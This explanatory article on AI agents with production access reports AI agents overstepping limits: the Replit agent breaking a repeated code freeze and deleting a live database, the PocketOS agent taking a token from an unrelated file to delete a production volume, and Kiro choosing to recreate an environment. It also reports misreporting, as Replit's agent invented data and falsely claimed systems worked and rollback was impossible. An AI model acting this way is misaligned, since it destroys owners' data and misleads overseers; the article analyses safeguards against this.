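# AI agents that run commands on live production systems: context, permissions, human override and recovery

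## What it means for an agent to run commands on a live system

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a tool or command, runs it, reads the result and chooses again until it judges the task done. Companies now give these agents access to the computers that run their websites and databases, where the agents investigate outages, change settings, restart programs and sometimes delete things. This work is part of operations, the job of keeping software running after it is written. At Google and many other firms, the people who do this job are called site reliability engineers (SREs).

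Software that operates other software is much older than language models. An automated operator is any program, AI or not, that changes a running system without a person issuing each command. Google's history of its own automation describes a 2009 program called Decider, which moved a database's main role from one machine to another in under 30 seconds 95% of the time. The earlier process had taken 30 to 90 minutes. Such programs follow rules that an engineer wrote in advance, whereas an agent composes its next command from whatever it has just read. The trade-press article *When AI Agents Get Production Access* describes this as a move from running instructions to making decisions. That description is fair, but the older programs could also do a lot of damage.

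### Production, staging and credentials

The production environment is the live system that real users and their data depend on. A staging environment is a copy in which engineers try things out, and where a mistake wastes only their own time. The copy is never exact. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on introducing changes gradually, notes that test environments differ from production and that some defects will get through. So a command that was harmless in staging can still do harm in production. The two environments are also easy to confuse, because the same command works in both, and often only a name, an address or a credential determines which one it reaches.

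A credential is what a person or program presents to prove that it is allowed to do something, such as a password, a key file or an access token. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. The server checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but it usually can't tell whether the sender is the engineer who created the token or a program that found it in a file. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue in *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's own agents, that agents should never use their developers' standing credentials, which are always valid. They want each agent to have an identity distinct from any person's and to get access only on demand.

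Suppose an engineer tells an agent that the checkout page is slow and asks it to fix the problem. The model receives this request and a description of the available tools. It writes text that names a tool and its settings, such as a search of the last hour's error log. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the search with whatever credentials it holds and adds the output to the text, and the model then writes the next step. Because the model only writes text, engineers can put limits in the harness or on the server, where they apply regardless of what the model writes.

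An agent that checks the result of a command too soon may be misled. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns users of its remote-command service that the effect of one command may not be immediately visible to the next. An agent that restarts a service and checks it a second later might read the old state, conclude that the restart failed, and restart the service again.

### Two senses of remote command execution

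Administrators use "remote command execution" to mean running commands on a machine from another location. In security, the term also means an outsider's ability to do this without authorisation.

AWS's Run Command service is of the authorised kind. Administrators use it to install applications, collect log files and change configurations on many machines at once. AWS's *Setting up Run Command* explains that an administrator first writes a policy that sets who may send commands and to which machines. A policy can restrict a user to machines with a particular label, such as the finance department's web servers. If the user sends a command to any other machine, the service returns "AccessDenied".

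MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example of an unauthorised command. A web page asks visitors for a domain name and pastes the answer into a lookup command. An attacker enters a domain name, a semicolon and a second command. On Unix systems a semicolon separates commands, so the server runs both. The second command has all the web application's privileges, and its activity may appear to come from the application's owner.

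The programmer of that page can fix the problem by rejecting any character that is not allowed in a domain name. There is no obvious equivalent for an agent, because its purpose is to turn free text into commands, and the logs, tickets and web pages it reads contain text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places text in such material so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can let the outsider use access that somebody granted for legitimate work.

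### Restarting a slow service

Restarting a program means stopping it and starting it again. Google's *Eliminating Toil* lists restarts, upgrades and sorting alerts among the maintenance tasks that any production service needs. A restart is often the right response to a problem. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends it when servers are deadlocked, each waiting for another, or when requests without a time limit have tied up their capacity.

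In one case from the same chapter, a restart would achieve almost nothing. A front end has 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time, and receives 1,000 requests a second. Normally about 100 threads are busy. Then part of its storage system fails, and 5% of requests hang until they reach a deadline of 100 seconds. Those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so about 80% of all requests fail. Restarting the front end would free every thread, but the storage fault would remain and another 50 requests would hang each second. By the same arithmetic, the threads would run out again in under twenty seconds.

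A restart can also make things worse. Many servers keep frequently requested data in an in-memory cache, which a restart empties. Until the cache refills, requests take longer and use more computing resources, so the service may fail under a load it handled easily before the restart. Google advises finding the cause of the problem before restarting servers, checking that the restart will not simply shift load onto other servers, trying it on a few machines first, and proceeding slowly.

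Operations teams had developed safeguards for this kind of work well before AI agents. Google's chapters describe many of them. Several of those chapters come from its book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which now has a completely rewritten edition that covers the impact of AI. The safeguards apply to the checkout restart roughly as follows.

The first principle to apply is least privilege. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", limiting both to the minimum access their tasks require. NCSC New Zealand's *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025) also apply it to applications, so extending it to an agent requires no new principle. For the restart, the agent should use an account that can restart the checkout service but can do nothing to the customer database. Google was late to adopt this approach. Its engineers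 once needed root, the account with full control of a machine, to run most commands on many machines. After a security mandate, Google replaced that access with small administration servers that accept a limited set of requests from authorised people.

In peer review, a second person checks a change before it takes effect. According to *Making “Push on Green” a Reality*, an article on Google's release process, all code there must pass peer review. When somebody types a restart command by hand, usually nobody reviews it first, which is one reason to put the restart in a reviewed script.

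A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For a restart command, it would list the machines about to restart. An engineer who expected four machines and sees forty learns the blast radius, which is how much of the system one wrong action can damage. The list would not show that the restarts would leave caches empty.

In a staged rollout, the engineer restarts a few servers (the canary) and compares them with the rest before continuing. In Google's example, a defective release makes 20% of requests fail, but if it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Restarting at a quiet hour is safest for users but reveals the least about what a restart at noon would do, because performance problems tend to appear only under heavy load.

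A change freeze is an agreed period, often around a holiday or a big sale, when nobody alters production except in an emergency. Freezes are meant to prevent incidents, since in Google's experience new software and new configurations trigger most of them. But a freeze is often just an announcement, and unless somebody has built it into the tools, the server will still accept a restart command.

Rollback returns a system to its previous version, and Google Cloud holds that no rollout is good without a rollback ready. This safeguard hardly applies to restarting a server, because nobody can undo a restart or recover what was only in the server's memory. An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state in useful time and at acceptable cost. By that standard, a restart is reversible only if the lost memory did not matter. A database also needs backups, which are copies of data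 that a team keeps elsewhere, but they are irrelevant to a web server that stores nothing.

The last step is logging. Google's administration servers recorded who made each request, its settings and its result. A log becomes an audit trail when the agent or person whose actions it records can't tamper with it, and when it shows who asked for an action, what happened, to which machine and on whose authority. Logging also creates a small risk. AWS's *Running commands on managed nodes* warns users not to put passwords in commands, because anyone with access to the log store can read them.

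### Operational context

The command to restart the checkout service may be two words long. An engineer who has looked after that service for some years would know a good deal more before typing it:

- whether this is production or a staging copy, and who is using it at this hour
- which other services call it, and how they behave when it disappears for half a minute
- whether its cache refills in a minute or in an hour
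- whether a colleague is in the middle of a deployment, a repair or a data migration
- whether a freeze is on
- why its odder settings are the way they are
- what happened the last time somebody restarted it, and whom to wake if it does not come back

Operational context is what an experienced operator knows beyond the command itself. A program can access some of it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a risk check before each agent action that considers current deployments, open incidents and the time of day. They note that taking a group of servers out of service may be harmless in normal conditions but risky at a regional peak. Other context is harder to look up. *When AI Agents Get Production Access*, an opinion piece, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent sees response times worsen after a deployment and rolls it back, which reopens a security hole that the deployment had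 just closed.

A real example from Google predates AI agents. Engineers had configured a very large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused, for speed. Any program could read this setting, but the automation that ran on the cluster a year later lacked the reason for it. The automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to wipe, and it wiped the whole cluster. Google had live copies of the data elsewhere and recovered.

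Both people and machines can have or lack context. Google also describes how it once gave a separate team the job of running other teams' setup automation for new clusters. The people on that team were not experts in the services and lacked the context. More than a thousand changes a day reached the affected systems, and the automation gradually missed steps and failed.

### Override authority

Override authority is both the recognised right and the technical means to refuse, stop or reverse an agent's action. During an outage, for example, a junior engineer may have a stop button but no right to press it, and the manager who has that right may be on a plane without access to the system.

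A team can have the power to refuse an agent's action, stop it or reverse it without having the other two. Teams usually refuse an action before it runs through an approval gate, where the action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Google grades its agents by autonomy level, which defines which steps (monitoring, investigating, approving, acting) the agent handles. At the higher levels, some actions don't need a person's approval.

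An engineer can stop an operation only while it is in progress, so the operation needs to run in stages. A restart that proceeds in groups of five servers can be halted after the first group, but if all the servers restart at once, there is nothing left to halt by the time anyone looks. Teams have long built switches for stopping things. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* mentions a set that protected the company's services during one launch, which engineers called "Make-children-cry switches". Engineers have less time to intervene when agents run the commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that failures can spread much faster and further than with human operators, and they require every agent action to be highly interruptible.

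People can reverse an action only after it has run, and only some actions can be reversed. Even an ordinary rollback gets harder as changes come faster. If thirty other changes have gone in since the bad one, returning to the last good version may also remove a security patch. The same paper calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem.

All three powers depend on somebody who still knows how the system works. Google's history of its automation discusses a worry from aviation and industry that operators lose practice as automation covers more of the daily work, and can no longer run the system by hand when the automation fails. An engineer in that position still has the authority and the means to override the automation, but has little idea when to do so.

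### What changes when the operator can replan

Several older safeguards depend on somebody reading the plan before it runs. The reviewer of a script, for example, sees the commands it will issue. When a person approves an agent's first command, the tenth does not exist yet, because it depends on the output of the previous nine. A dry run has the same limit, since it covers one command and does not show what the agent will do after reading the result. Permissions and logs do not depend on a plan, because they apply to each command as it arrives, whoever or whatever sent it.

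This is why some engineers treat the problem as one of access control. Papapanagiotou and colleagues come close to that view when they say that no single tool should be able to take down production, whoever calls it. Others want a person to approve every change, because a person may know about the sale, the migration or the strange disk. The usual reply is that approval does not scale. Google argued before AI agents that manual oversight is wasteful where most changes are trivial, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect people reviewing large amounts of machine-written code to tire and approve it without proper checks.

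The access-control view works well when an agent has permissions its task doesn't need, but it helps less with the restart. An agent whose job includes restarting the checkout service must have permission to restart it, and that permission is as valid in the middle of the sale as at the quietest hour of the week. A person, a rule in the tools or better information for the agent has to settle the timing. Which of these safeguards still work when the operator is a fast program that can replan between any two steps?

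## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's live database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Both owners published angry accounts within days, and both hosting companies responded publicly. Both owners got their data back, which some published summaries leave out. Few of the safeguards from the restart example were in place. In the Replit case, the change freeze existed only as text in the agent's input.

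### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build and run applications by telling an AI agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days there building an application on a database of business contacts. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Previews, tests and live use all shared one database. In its account of the incident, SaaStr calls the agent's direct access to live data the biggest issue and says it had never expected the databases to be the same.

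By the eighth day, before the deletion, Lemkin was already dealing with unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database* (2025) reports 4,000 invented users. The German technology site heise notes in *Artificial intelligence* that the agent had also falsely stated in a performance report that almost all systems worked.

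Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and the agent's instructions in a file called replit.md were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. He repeated the order in the chat, eleven times in capital letters by his count, but the agent kept changing code. Lemkin posted that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, then reported that the agent had broken his again seconds after that post.

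On the ninth day, Lemkin found the records gone. Public knowledge of the command comes from the agent's replies, which he posted as screenshots. The agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" because the database "appeared empty". That command starts whatever script the project has defined as "db:push", usually one that alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the code. The agent reported the loss of records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

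That explanation is incomplete. If the database already looked empty, either an earlier step had emptied it, in which case db:push did not destroy the records, or the agent had misread a query. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't check what happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a post-mortem.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this for a while, but it was false. LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that "the rollback did work". Accounts agree that the data came back but differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, heise mentions a backup that he could import, and Masad spoke of a one-click restore. Replit's quick-start documentation already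 explained that a rollback covers database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which it needed to answer Lemkin's question.

According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the data was permanently lost and the agent invented data to cover up the error. Lemkin's posts contradict the claim of permanent loss. The claim of a cover-up is also doubtful, because he was already complaining about invented data the day before he discovered the deletion. The false statement about rollback did come after the deletion, but missing documentation explains it at least as well as concealment does.

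The stakes were also smaller than the headlines implied. heise reports that the deleted data was real but the application was a demo, and The Stack thought "production" was a rather grand word for a hastily built pet project. Still, it was the live system, and nobody had meant to put it at risk.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. His long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the main source for what happened on his side. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that one part of the system was presenting a credential that another part did not accept.

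The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove website addresses. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to a service. The request contained the operation volumeDelete and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with its backups. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

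Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied that this should not be possible. Crane restored the service from the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers standing at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS customers who had signed up in the previous three months were still paying through Stripe, the payment service, but had no account in the restored database.

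Published accounts disagree about several of the facts, most of which can be settled:

- *The date.* The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote on a Saturday about the previous afternoon, and he places a Railway announcement of 23 April on the day before the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April, which is when Crane announced the recovery.
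- *The outage.* OECD's summary also reports a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, "30+ hours" is the time that had passed since the deletion when he was writing, with Railway still unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. His customers were by then working again from the old backup. He does not give the length of the outage itself.
- *The data.* Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April, though not that it was complete. So the data was missing for about three days, and the word "all" rests on Railway.
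- *The backups.* Crane quoted Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer. He did not specify which copy Railway restored. Crane had no way of knowing that either existed.

This account does not include Cursor's version of events. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

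### What would have stopped each step

Some of the steps below went wrong because the agent lacked a fact that an experienced operator would have known or looked up. But the agent violated the freeze even though it had the relevant fact in its input.

| Step | Context the agent lacked | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: changes during the freeze | None; the order was in its input | Taking away its ability to write during a freeze |
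| Replit: a command that altered live data | That tests and live users shared one database | Separate databases, with the live one read-only for the agent |
| Replit: the claim that rollback was impossible | Replit's documentation on backups | A person who reads the documentation and tries the restore |
| PocketOS: deletion as the fix for a credential mismatch | Why the credentials did not match | An approval gate before any deletion |
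| PocketOS: a token from an unrelated file | What the token was for | A token that can only change website addresses |
| PocketOS: a delete request for a live volume | Which environment used the volume | A staging-only token, or a confirmation that reaches a person |
| PocketOS: immediate deletion | That the API had no waiting period | Delayed deletion |
| PocketOS: backups that vanished with the volume | Where the backups were | Backups that the same token cannot reach |

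Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively root and could not be restricted. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, and that this one was the widest kind, valid for the whole account. He conceded that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. But the ordinary tokens he lists differ in which part of an account they cover, and he mentions no limit on what they can do there. (Applications that customers connect through Railway's sign-in get finer permissions.) A token for managing the live site's addresses needs access to production, so by his description a narrower token might well have deleted the same volume. Crane was therefore right to ask for tokens that can also be restricted by operation.

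Railway's API ran any authenticated request immediately because customers' release scripts depended on that. Adding a confirmation step is hard because a script can't answer an unexpected question. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and he suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would not have helped much here. It slows down a person who is clicking too fast, but the agent had already supplied the volume's identifier and could have supplied its name just as easily. A text message to Crane's phone would probably have worked if it had identified the volume as production.

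Delayed deletion is the most convincing of these safeguards for this case because nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. Crane noticed within minutes. Railway already gave people 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions through its API were immediate and permanent. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same delay to the API.

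The delay has since caused at least one misunderstanding. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user called meirelon reported that Railway's deletions had no effect. The deletions had worked, but the volumes stayed listed during the waiting period, and meirelon kept sending the same commands. An agent could make the same mistake, as when it checks a restart too soon.

Abdelwahab also wants agents to use routes that Railway has designed for them, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects that the customer picks. That is sensible for customers who set it up. But Crane's agent found a token and wrote its own request, and it could do that again, even with a safe route available, as long as a working token is left in a file.

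Better access control would have prevented the loss, and Abdelwahab's post partly supports calling this an access-control failure, since the API treated the request exactly as it would have treated one from a script. But a script for managing website addresses would not have searched other files for a credential after a login problem, and it would never have called volumeDelete. The over-powerful token may have existed for some time without causing harm, but it became dangerous once the operator was an agent that could look for ways around an obstacle.

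### Instructions and enforced limits

The rules in replit.md and in Cursor's settings are text in the model's input. Developers train models to follow such text, and the models usually do. But the text can only influence what the model writes next, or as Crane puts it, "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". If the model writes a forbidden command anyway, the harness passes it to the server, which checks the credential but not the rule. Writing the rule eleven times may make a violation less likely, but it doesn't block one.

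An enforced limit, such as the one behind AWS's "AccessDenied", makes a forbidden command fail. After Lemkin's complaint, Replit moved toward such limits by starting to give each application separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the development database as the new default. Replit's documentation describes a later design in which the agent reads production data through a replica, a read-only copy that the service keeps up to date. Other products, including Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, keep credentials away from the agent.

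Replit also announced a planning mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code. Such a mode is an enforced limit if the harness removes the agent's tools for writing changes. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it amounted to a real freeze. Enforcement can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team called it a critical bug in how the editor's planning mode enforced its restrictions. Engineers can find and fix such a bug and test the fix, but no comparable test shows that a model will always obey a written instruction.

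Instructions are still useful because they can express rules that a permission system can't, such as "find out why the credentials differ before you change anything". Nobody knows how many deletions such instructions have prevented, because prevented deletions don't make the news.

Written rules can also be worded too narrowly. One rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted forbade destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the rule's examples were ways of overwriting that history. Read literally, the rule did not cover a request to delete a disk at a hosting company. Most engineers would have understood it to cover that too, and judging by what the agent wrote afterwards, so would the agent, but that did not prevent the deletion.

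### The agents' confessions

Both incidents became famous largely because of what the agents wrote when their users demanded an explanation. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and rated the disaster 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a rating. The agent at PocketOS listed the principles it had violated, in a text that Crane presented as "the agent on the record, in writing". It wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation.

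A language model produces a "confession" the way it answers any other question, by generating text that fits its input. That input contains the earlier commands and their results, the rules, and the user's accusation. The model usually has no other record of how it chose the command, although the word "confession" suggests that it remembers. If it wrote out its reasoning beforehand and the harness kept it, that text is better evidence than a later explanation, though it may also be incomplete.

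The wording of the question also matters, because it already included the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", and the agent only had to agree on those points. It added the numbers of lost records, which somebody could check against the restored database. It also wrote that it had "panicked", a common word in human accounts of such mistakes and a natural one for a language model to produce here. Nobody observed a state of panic, and the word doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

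In the same conversation, Replit's agent wrote that it had deleted the database without permission and that a rollback was impossible. The second statement was false, so the agent's account of the deletion is not enough on its own to prove what happened.

The PocketOS explanation is more plausible because the task was in staging, the token worked across environments, and a wrong guess about the command's scope would account for the rest. But anyone who had read the log could have written the same explanation, so it adds little. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot.

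Investigators can use the parts of an agent's explanation that they can check elsewhere. If the agent names a command, a file or a time, they can compare it with the hosting company's records. In the PocketOS case, Railway's account confirms the request, the token and the volume. The reason for the deletion remains a reasonable guess. To learn more, investigators could run the same model many times in a copy of the system, with the same files and rules, and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or the presence of the token. The public accounts of these incidents describe no such experiment.

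### Later cases with other models

Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, so he said that Opus 4.6 was the most capable one on sale. Stronger models have been released since. It is difficult to tell from individual incidents whether they still make the same error, but two more incidents from 2026 are informative.

The earlier one happened on 26 February, two months before PocketOS. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to AWS. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering, and he wanted the new site to share that platform's infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against sharing, but Grigorev decided that a separate setup was not worth the trouble and expense. He was working with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys servers, networks and databases from a written description.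 According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it ran Terraform's destroy command on the live platform.

In his post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev reports that this wiped two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with all the automated snapshots. AWS helped him restore the database in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a support plan that adds 10% to his bill. He blames his over-reliance on the agent. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* mentions that he teaches Terraform, and attributes the loss to a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. The agent had given good advice at the outset, but Grigorev had the authority to overrule it and did so.

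In the more recent case, the agent was running Claude Opus 5. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates the incident to 28 July 2026, while another summary listed there places it in early August. A developer had given the agent write access to the live database of a personal project and left it to repair the database's structure. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command in Prisma, a tool for managing database structures. To compare two versions of a structure, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

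A human reviewer might easily have approved this command, because "diff" is the usual name for a comparison and comparisons are normally harmless. To see the danger, the reviewer would have had to recognise that one address in the settings pointed to production. A read-only credential for production would have stopped the command even if nobody had noticed the address.

In each of these incidents, the agent could destroy a live resource, and neither the resource's name nor its address showed that it was live clearly enough to prevent the mistake. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the same operation also deleted, or seemed to delete, the owner's usual backups, but a hosting company recovered the data by another method.

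So several generations of models have made this error. We can't tell whether it has become rarer, because nobody has published the number of similar tasks that ended well, and incident databases don't record successful migrations. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained, in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that "dumb models" such as Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 had never wiped the database. One person's experience can't show that Opus 5 is more dangerous than those models. People also tend to give a better model wider access and watch it less closely, and either habit could lead to more deletions even if the model makes fewer mistakes per command.

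## Two Amazon outages, one with an AI agent and one without

When the Financial Times linked a December 2025 outage at AWS to an AI agent, Amazon replied that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". One outage can't show whether that is true, but two earlier AWS failures give some idea of what can go wrong without an agent. In October 2025, AWS had a far larger outage in which automation that used no AI took down a database service. In 2012, an AWS developer deleted production data by mistake.

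### How DynamoDB lost its address

Many AWS customers, and many of AWS's other services, depend on a database service called DynamoDB. To reach it, a program first looks up its name in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. In US-EAST-1, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia, DynamoDB's name leads to hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests across servers. The correct addresses change constantly as AWS adds capacity and hardware fails, so software updates the DNS records.

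AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of that software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and produces plans that specify which of them should get traffic and in what proportion. The Enactor puts the newest plan into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained in a conference talk that an Enactor has to hold a lock on a name while it changes that name's records. If it can't get the lock, it waits and tries again. Kazuya published an automatically generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

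Late on 19 October 2025, two Enactors collided. The plan numbers here are ones that Howard made up for illustration:

1. One Enactor takes plan 110, checks once that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts working through DynamoDB's various names.
2. It fails to get a lock several times in a row. Meanwhile the Planner keeps producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applies plan 145 to every name, then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145.
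4. The first Enactor finally gets its lock and installs plan 110 on the main name for the region, over the newer plan. It does not repeat the check from step 1, which is now out of date.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is old. Plan 110 is now the one in use, so the name has no addresses left.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, anyone who looked up that name got a valid reply with no address in it, and new connections to DynamoDB failed.

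Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. The clean-up treated a plan as unused because it was old, much as Google's automation once treated a machine as holding no data because its first disk was unused. In both cases, the missing operational context was whether the program was about to destroy something in use.

Tighter permissions would not have prevented the October outage, because the clean-up has to be able to delete old plans, and this was an old plan. Having a person approve each plan would also be impractical, since the Planner produces them continuously. The obvious safeguard is to check, as part of the deletion itself, that no live name points to the plan.

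### Why people had to repair it

The Enactors run continuously, so one of them should soon have installed a newer plan and ended the outage, but a safeguard prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changed the active plan, it also updated a rollback record pointing to the previous one, so that an operator could go back. It made both changes in a single transaction, so if one failed, neither took effect. Once the active plan was gone, the rollback record had no previous plan to point to. The code couldn't handle that, so every update failed. All three Enactors ran the same code, so they all got stuck.

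Engineers took 50 minutes to identify DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage. Hundreds of alarms were going off, and Howard's colleagues missed the one that pointed directly at the cause. Many of their repair tools didn't work because they relied on a working Enactor. The DNS records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which suited machines but slowed down tired people in the middle of the night. The team restored the records at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as old DNS answers expired.

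The wider outage lasted until the following afternoon. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, relies on a program that must regularly renew its hold on each physical machine, and many of these holds had lapsed while DynamoDB was down. The program couldn't renew them all before they timed out again, so it queued more and more attempts. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, they limited the incoming work and restarted selected hosts, which emptied the queues. Later, automatic health checks began taking healthy load balancers out of service because network settings were reaching new servers late. Engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the capacity came back.

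People were useful that night partly because they could turn automation off. They had a switch, permission to use it, and an understanding of the consequences. At 5:38 a.m. they finished disabling DNS management in every AWS region. By Howard's account, they knew by then that there was a race condition and that it could strike anywhere, but not exactly what it was. They also knew that they couldn't easily add capacity without the automation, but that DynamoDB could manage for a while because it plans its capacity weeks or months ahead.

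AWS had a fix ready by 22 October and deployed in all regions by 28 October. In the later analysis, engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to search megabytes of logs. It pointed to a failure at 6:49:33 UTC, but the outage had begun at 6:48, so it had found an effect rather than the cause. Howard still thought it was a great help because it narrowed the search. The team also used it to compare the production code with a mathematical model of the system. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had diverged from it over the years.

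### Cost Explorer, December 2025

The mid-December outage involved a much less important service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The service went down for customers in mainland China, and the public heard little about the outage until the Financial Times published its report in February 2026.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. It began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that changes normally require. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there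 had been at least two such outages and that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The employee called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

Amazon replied on 20 February in a post headed *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The user was an AWS engineer. Amazon said the problem came from a misconfigured role and could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the event had affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it.

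The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no other figure for its length. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, states as fact, without giving a source, that Kiro tore down and replaced the environment using CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from a written description. He also objects to "one of 39 regions" because he says Cost Explorer failed for AWS's whole mainland China business. Amazon's fuller statement to The Decoder mentions one of the two regions there.

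The second outage, which reportedly involved another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer, is disputed. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore disputing where the event happened, and it has not said what the tool did.

### Was the agent incidental?

Amazon made two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the same thing *could* happen with any tool or by hand, which is certainly true, as an earlier AWS outage shows. On 24 December 2012, according to AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012), a developer accidentally ran a maintenance process against the production data of AWS's load-balancing service and deleted part of it without noticing. Some requests still worked, which puzzled the team for hours, and the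 first attempt at recovery took several more hours and failed. At the worst point, 6.8% of the running load balancers in the region were affected, and the service was not back to normal until almost 24 hours after the deletion. Each use of that data should have needed approval, but a configuration error had given the developer permanent access.

Amazon's other, much stronger claim is that the involvement of AI was a coincidence, meaning that an engineer doing the same job with the same role would have been about as likely to cause an outage. The 2012 case doesn't support that, because the developer ran a process on the wrong data without ever deciding to delete anything, whereas in the Financial Times account the agent considered the problem and chose deletion as the solution. A confirmation showing the word "production" might well have stopped the developer, but not necessarily an agent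 that meant to rebuild a production environment.

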